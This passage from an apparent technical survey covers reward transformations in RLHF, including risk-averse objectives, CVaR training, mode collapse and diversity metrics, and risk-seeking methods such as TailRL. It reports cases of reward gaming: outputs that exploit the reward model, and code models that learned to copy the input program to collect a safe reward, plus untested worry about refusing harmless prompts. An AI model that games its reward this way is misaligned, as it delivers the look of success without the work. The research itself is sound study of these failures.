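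Zhao and colleagues suspect that generalisation explains this result. What the model learns from moderately bad responses may carry over to worse ones. The sampling limit also favours the higher threshold, because more responses fall below −3 than below −5, so the penalty applies more often. A developer who wants to reduce very rare failures could therefore start with a training threshold a few points above the evaluation threshold.

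### Exponential utility

The exponential penalty is closely related to exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion in economics. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this utility and derives its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that is worth as much as the uncertain one. With k for the degree of risk aversion, it is

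C_k = −(1/k) · log E[exp(−kr)]

As k approaches zero, C_k approaches the average reward. For small k, expanding the logarithm gives

C_k ≈ E[r] − (k/2) · Var(r)

Maximising C_k therefore trades some average reward for lower variance. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) likewise describes the variance as this measure's sensitivity near the risk-neutral case.

The approximation is exact when rewards follow a bell curve, but it can be badly wrong for rare failures. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's responses scores −8 and the rest score 2. The average reward is 1.999 and the variance is 0.01. With k = 1, the approximation gives 1.994, but the exact value of C_k is 0.84. A variance penalty would barely lower the score for this failure. It would also discourage unusually good answers, because they raise the variance too.

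The gradient of C_k links exponential utility to RePULSe. Differentiating the logarithm gives

∇C_k = −(1/k) · E_low[∇ log π]

which is the extra term in RePULSe's update, up to a constant factor. Apart from sampling error, RePULSe therefore maximises E[r] + λk·C_k for each prompt. The second model, q, makes it possible to estimate the gradient of exponential utility even when π rarely produces the responses that dominate it.

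Exponential utility can also be written as a contest with an adversary. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025), a paper on a different kind of generative model, gives the identity for losses. For rewards it becomes

C_k = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + (1/k) · KL(Q‖π) }

The adversary chooses a distribution Q with a low average reward but is penalized for moving away from π. Its best choice is π_low. The penalty shrinks as k grows, so Q stays near π when k is small and concentrates on the worst responses when k is large.

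Unlike CVaR, exponential utility is not a coherent risk measure, because doubling every reward does not double C_k. A developer who rescales the reward therefore has to retune k, whereas the share α in CVaR keeps its meaning. *CurveRL* (2026) studies a version with a positive exponent, (1/k)·log E[exp(kr)], for training on reasoning problems. This version favours occasional successes, which is the opposite of what a developer wants when reducing rare failures.

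### Training on conditional value at risk

CVaR can also serve as a training objective. A standard formula for it is

CVaR_α = max over v of { v − (1/α) · E[max(v − r, 0)] }

and the best v is the α-quantile. For a fixed v, maximising this expression is the same as training on min(r, v)/α. The CVaR objective is therefore a ceiling on the reward that moves as the model improves. With α = 0.1, about 90% of responses lie above the ceiling and receive the same reward.

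*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The algorithm starts by training on every response in a batch, so that the model can learn from good ones, then gradually reduces the batch to the worst-scoring share, α. A sensitivity test used values of α from 0.2 to 0.4. The next table gives GPT-2's average scores on the hardest prompts, where higher is better.

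| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Non-toxic text, Jigsaw prompts | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Non-toxic text, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between the three training runs. The film-review gain is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51. The "tail" in these results consists of prompts that were already negative or toxic, and the scores are averages over the responses to them. The scores therefore measure how well a model handles difficult prompts, not how often it gives a terrible response to an ordinary one.

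In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose the level of caution after training. A separate network predicts the ceiling v for each prompt and each α. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. They compared the single model with separate models they trained at fixed values of α using the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. The next table gives the average scores of the worst 20% and worst 80% of outputs on a harmlessness task and a film-review task.

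| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Single adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On harmlessness, training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst fifth of outputs without lowering the broader average. On film reviews, the same training improved the worst fifth but appeared to lower the broader average from 0.89 to 0.79. Training at α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary training, left the worst fifth of reviews scoring lower than before fine-tuning. The film-review differences are only suggestive because scores varied widely between the five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25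 for the models trained at fixed α.

Liu, Wu and colleagues also used a language model as an independent judge. On harmlessness, the judge chose the separately trained models over the adjustable one in 52% to 56% of comparisons, so the single adjustable model was more convenient but slightly worse. They leave open how a developer should choose α.

The smallest α in these main experiments was 10%, a thousand times the failure rate of 0.01% considered earlier. CVaR training cannot easily use an α that small, because it discards the responses above the quantile. A batch of 250 would usually contain no response from the worst 0.01%, and keeping only the single worst response would amount to using α = 0.4%. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of CVaR methods that sample only from the model being trained.

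### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

A developer can also limit harm by adding a constraint and leaving the reward unchanged. The earlier Safe RLHF method scores harm with a separate cost model and keeps the average cost below a limit, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The goal is stochastic dominance, which means the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. The paper reports more harmless responses than Safe RLHF and similar helpfulness.

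The training constraint used by Chittepu and colleagues is weaker than this goal. It compares the two models' costs at each quantile, counts any deterioration as zero, and requires the average improvement to exceed a minimum. If costs fall by 2 points at 99% of the quantiles and rise by 20 points at the worst 1%, the average improvement is still 1.98. The model would still meet a minimum of 1, even though its worst outputs became much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to the highest costs, which suits rare failures better. A developer would still need to check the worst quantiles directly and draw enough samples to estimate them.

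### Fluency and evasive answers

Stronger risk aversion can also make text less natural. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered α from 0.4 to 0.2 on film reviews, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written text, rose from 46.3 to 48.6. The average return during training was also lower than with ordinary RLHF. This is weak evidence about the final model, because the risk-averse method deliberately removed the best responses from its batches.

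Evasiveness is harder to assess, because a refusal may get a safe score whether or not the question was harmful. In sample outputs from Zhao and colleagues, the 135-million-parameter model deflected a request about stealing cryptocurrency with "As a neutral AI, I don't have personal experiences", but still answered ordinary questions about drinking water and unblocking a drain. The researchers did not measure how often the model avoided harmless requests. A developer can check this by comparing refusal rates on harmless prompts before and after training, including prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

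## Checking diversity and the quality of the best answers

Fine-tuning on a reward tends to make a model's answers less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites studies that found this loss of variety in reasoning and other tasks. A reward histogram can't show the loss, because many different texts may have the same score. Training on transformed rewards narrows the spread of scores but doesn't necessarily narrow the range of texts.

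### Narrow scores and narrow texts

Suppose a user asks for a bakery name, and the starting model is equally likely to give each of three good names. Their centred rewards are 5, 6 and 7. The ideal solution π* divides the probability among them as follows.

| Transformation | β | Name at 5 | Name at 6 | Name at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | under 0.001% | 0.005% | 99.995% |
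| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.1 | 32% | 34% | 34% |

If training also removes the names that score below the reference, the log-sigmoid model still produces three names, all scoring between 5 and 7. Training on the raw reward keeps favouring the highest-scoring name, however small its lead.

Saturation only keeps good answers in their starting proportions, so a name that the starting model rarely gives stays rare relative to the others. This protection also depends on the KL coefficient β, because a curve is effectively flat only where differences in the transformed reward are small compared with β. At β = 0.005, the log-sigmoid would split the three names 15%, 36% and 49%.

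### Entropy in the five-output example

Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Its exponential is the number of equally likely outputs that would give the same entropy. The next table gives both measures for the earlier example with terrible, bad, ordinary, good and suspicious outputs.

| Model | β | KL from the start | Entropy | Equivalent number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
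| Starting model | | 0 | 1.14 | 3.1 |
| Raw reward | 1 | 3.6 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| Raw reward | 4.26 | 0.15 | 1.22 | 3.4 |

At β = 1, the raw reward appears to greatly reduce diversity, because the suspicious output receives 96% of the probability. At equal KL divergence, however, the raw-reward model is more diverse than the transformed-reward model and has higher entropy than the starting model.

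Most of that extra entropy is unwelcome. Bad and suspicious outputs make up 21% of the raw-reward model's responses and 8% of the log-sigmoid model's. The raw-reward model splits the probability between the ordinary and the good output 53 to 47, and the log-sigmoid model splits it almost evenly, so the two models offer nearly the same variety of acceptable answers. But if the suspicious output is actually excellent, some of the raw-reward model's extra variety is useful. A developer therefore has to judge the quality of the outputs before measuring their diversity.

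### Why training loses diversity

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself leads to narrow output. They start from the formula for the odds of two responses under π*. If the starting model gives both responses equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. With the same β, applying a sigmoid to centred rewards of 5 and 5.1 would give a factor of only 1.9.

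*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps some probability on every response the starting model can give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one kind of output. But the theorem still holds when a response's probability is 10⁻⁴³, which is so low that no user will ever see it.

Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. Standard training minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), which penalises a model little for missing some of the answers that π* favours. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore adds a loss that matches the model's probabilities to a target distribution within each group of samples, to approximate the forward KL, KL(π*‖π). For pass-or-fail rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which moving towards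 the forward KL improved diversity but reduced precision somewhat.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can reach the same target by minimising either divergence, so the target's shape matters more. Their argument assumes perfect optimisation. A real run stops before reaching the target, and the direction of the divergence can then affect which answers the model misses. Both explanations can hold, but a reward transformation changes only the target.

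*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising the average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that without a KL penalty the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. This could give poor answers too much probability. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand poor ones have 0.01 each, the poor ones together get 91% of the probability.

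GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more selective remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It leaves rewards below a threshold unchanged. Above the threshold, each response y gets

R(z) + β · (log π0(z) − log π0(y))

where z is the good response that the starting model π0 is most likely to give. The second term is a bonus for rarity, and it exactly cancels the starting model's preferences, so every good response has the same probability under the ideal solution. MARA is in effect a ceiling plus a rarity bonus.

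In one test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting a single number, usually the 1 that the starting model already preferred. Many MARA runs output both about equally often. With equal rewards, the ideal solution for the ordinary runs keeps the starting model's proportions, so these runs collapsed further than that solution unless the starting model almost never wrote the other number. Chance may explain this, since a number that appears more often in early batches gets more reinforcement, and a weak KL penalty does little to correct the imbalance. Training with a saturated reward could lose diversity in the same way.

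### Measuring diversity

A developer can compare two runs in five steps:

1. Choose checkpoints with the same KL divergence, or with the same average score from an independent judge.
2. Draw the same number of responses per prompt from each, such as 16, with the same temperature and length limit.
3. Discard the responses that the judge considers unacceptable, and report how many remain.
4. Measure diversity within each prompt, using equal numbers of the remaining responses, and then average over prompts.
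5. Do the same for the starting model.

Measuring within each prompt matters because a model with one stock answer per prompt can look varied when a developer pools all the prompts.

Distinct n-grams measure variety of wording by the share of short word sequences that do not repeat earlier ones, so two paraphrases of one idea score well. Long answers score badly unless the measure corrects for length. Embedding distance compares the meaning of answers, using numerical representations from a second model. For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can group the correct solutions by method and count the groups.

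These measures can give conflicting results. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then tested the trained model on creative questions. In the next table, RLOO is a critic-free algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, and "Distinct answers" is the average number of functionally different responses.

| Model | Score from a second reward model | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
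|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Every trained model used more varied wording than the starting model but covered a narrower range of meanings. A team that measured only n-grams would conclude that reinforcement learning had increased diversity. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version of MARA shows a noticeable gain. The models were not compared at matched KL.

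The same paper's molecule-design tests show a similar conflict. On one task, MARA found more different high-scoring molecules than the baseline (6,834 versus 6,569), but they covered fewer structurally separate groups (59 versus 67).

Reasoning studies often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose model A solves each problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 is 99.9% for A and 50% for B. Pass@k can therefore show that a model has lost the ability to solve some problems, but it doesn't measure whether the model can solve a problem in more than one way.

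None of the transformation studies discussed here appears to compare the diversity of texts under sigmoid and raw rewards. MARA comes closest, since it also removes reward differences above a threshold, but it adds a rarity bonus, which no sigmoid does. The prediction that saturation benefits diversity is therefore untested. A team that already has matched-KL runs could test it without further training by sampling and scoring more responses.

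### Bounded functions of preference

Preference data contain a related cause of concentration. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider training that maximises

E[Ψ(p)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where p is the probability that a response beats one from a comparison model and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives ordinary raw-reward training.

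This function has no upper limit. If annotators always prefer one answer to another, the reward gap is infinite and the losing answer gets zero probability at every β. With little data this can happen by chance, because an answer that wins 80% of comparisons on average has a 51% chance of winning all of its first three. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF often avoids this because regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting such results exactly. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

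Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. This is the quantity that PAR estimates when the comparison responses come from the starting model. IPO learns it from labelled pairs, without a reward model. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser. Counting the pair in both orders, the loss is

(h − 1/β)² + h²

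which is smallest at h = 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, training therefore aims to multiply the odds by 148 and then stops. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows. The evidence for IPO in the paper comes from small illustrative problems, not language models.

The log-sigmoid corresponds to Ψ(p) = log p, which has an upper limit but no lower one. It keeps the KL penalty effective among good answers, but an answer that never wins still gets zero probability. That is useful if the answer is dangerous, but it does harm if the reward model has wrongly given a good answer a very low score.

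### Rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones

Rewarding one correct answer takes probability from the other correct answers, while penalising a wrong answer raises the probability of all the correct ones. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Multiplying A's odds by ten raises A to 81% but cuts B to 2.7%. Dividing the wrong answer's odds by ten instead raises A to 65% and B to 22%, which keeps their ratio at three to one.

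*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this difference by training only on penalties for incorrect answers. Pass@k improved over a wide range of k, often matching or exceeding PPO and GRPO, and the answers stayed diverse. The paper also proposes keeping the rewards for correct answers but giving the penalties more weight.

Once typical responses score well above the reference, a saturated reward applies almost all of its correction to bad answers. This may help preserve variety among good answers.

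*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors, so large penalties are not always the most instructive. If the goal is better reasoning, this favours a curve that is steep just below the reference. Reducing rare harmful outputs still requires the curve to slope far below the reference.

### What saturation costs at the top

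A reward transformation that is flat at the top also discards real differences between good and excellent answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that accuracy matters most in the high-reward region. They treat both the true reward and the reward model's score as ranks between 0 and 1. In the ideal solution, a response that the reward model ranks at u has a weight proportional to exp(u/β), so mistakes near u = 1 have the largest effect. The KL divergence depends only on β. Their formula gives the following win rates against the starting model when the reward model reverses the order within half of the responses.

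| β | KL | All ranks correct | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

Reversing the reward's ranking of the top half of answers makes the win rate rise and then fall as the model moves further from its starting point, as in reward overoptimisation. Reversing the bottom half barely lowers the win rate. Zhang and colleagues find that, at moderate divergence, ranking just the best 10% correctly is nearly enough to match a fully correct ranking. However, the win rate is an average, so it is a poor guide to rare dangerous answers.

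These results do not contradict the case that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made for the log-sigmoid. They are a reason to improve the reward for the highest-scoring outputs, and the log-sigmoid limits the damage when the reward for those outputs is poor. Victor Veitch is an author of both papers.

To improve the reward, Zhang and colleagues use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so it can't exceed 1, and excellent answers may tie. Their method shows a language model the two best responses found so far and asks it to add criteria that distinguish them. The reward stays bounded but better distinguishes between excellent answers.

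On health questions, Qwen3-8B-Base trained with GRPO had a win rate against Qwen3-8B of 21.7% with the initial rubrics, 26.5% after the rubrics were refined on one pair of strong answers, and 34.4% after refinement on four varied pairs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which probably inflated the win rates. But the score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

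### Objectives that favour rare successes

Some researchers transform the reward in the opposite direction, so that rare high scores influence training the most. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise the risk-seeking form of the exponential utility from the previous section, (1/η) · log E[exp(ηr)] with positive η.

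They prove that an ordinary policy-gradient step can make the best answer less likely. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a decent one (0.6) 90% of the time and a useless one (0) otherwise. With a separate logit for each answer, a step of size 1 lowers the probability of the excellent answer from 1% to 0.97%, because the decent answer beats the average and appears far more often. With η = 4, the same step raises that probability slightly. In their test with 100 possible actions, ordinary training stayed at a reward of 0.6, while training with η of at least 4 reached the best reward of 1. Making η too large slowed learning.

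Jiang and colleagues also report better pass@k on mathematics problems, with no loss in pass@1. The rewards for these problems are pass or fail, so applying a nonlinear transformation to each response's reward would only rescale the rewards. The gain must come from the logarithm outside the average, which gives hard prompts more weight.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailRL, a method for rewards between 0 and 1. TailRL maximises the average of log P(r > τ) over all thresholds τ, which gives more weight to thresholds that few responses pass, without requiring a curve to be chosen in advance. The gradient equals the sum over k of 1/k times the gradient of the expected best-of-k reward, so TailRL improves results for both one sample and many.

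In a batch, TailRL divides the credit at each threshold equally among the responses that pass it. Responses with rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 receive credits of 0, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67. After subtracting the mean, the advantages are −0.25, −0.08, −0.08 and 0.42, so training discourages the two responses with a reward of 0.5, which would have an advantage of zero under the raw reward.

One experiment compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO on a task with a shortcut. Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow C++ programs, and the reward was the measured speedup, or zero if the new program failed its tests. Copying the input gave a safe reward of 1. Before training, only 2.1% of attempts were both correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts averaged only 0.98 times the original speed for GRPO and 0.96 times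 for RLOO. With TailRL, the best attempts averaged 7.7 times the original speed, though fewer of the programs were correct.

TailRL also had a higher average reward, 2.92 compared with just under 1 for GRPO and RLOO. Since GRPO and RLOO were meant to maximise average reward, this suggests that they explored poorly, not only that they had a different goal. A sigmoid centred on the input's speed would probably have made the problem worse by shrinking the reward for large speedups.

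### Deciding whether to flatten the top

*CurveRL* notes that research on risk-sensitive training has found no single best utility function, because the choice depends on the designer's attitude to risk. The choice of reward transformation also depends on how much the developer can trust the highest scores and how many samples the deployed system draws.

In the five-output example at equal divergence, eight samples include the highest-scoring output 60% of the time under the raw reward and 26% of the time under the log-sigmoid. The raw reward is much better if that output is a program that has passed thorough tests. But if the output exploits the reward model, and the same reward model picks the response that users see, users get the exploit 60% of the time under the raw reward.

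Flattening the reward therefore suits open-ended chat with a learned reward model, especially when users see only one answer and a bad one could have serious consequences. A steep or risk-seeking reward suits code, proofs and simulations when a reliable check can reject failures before anyone uses them.

A developer can test how well the reward model ranks high-scoring responses by collecting several hundred pairs in which both responses score well above the reference, and asking an independent judge to choose the better one in each pair. If training ends up using only the top tenth of the starting model's responses, a perfect ranking within that tenth would push the win rate towards 100%, treating them all as ties would give 95%, and a reversed ranking would push it towards 90%. If the reward model agrees with the judge clearly more than half the time, flattening the reward discards useful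 information. Agreement near 50% means that a steep reward increases divergence and reduces diversity without improving quality, and agreement below 50% suggests an exploit.

The judge should also compare the best answers from each run. For each prompt, the developer draws eight responses from each run, uses the deployed selector to pick one from each set, and asks the judge which of the two is better. If the transformed run wins with single samples but loses this comparison, saturation has probably removed some of the best answers, and a higher reference score may recover them.
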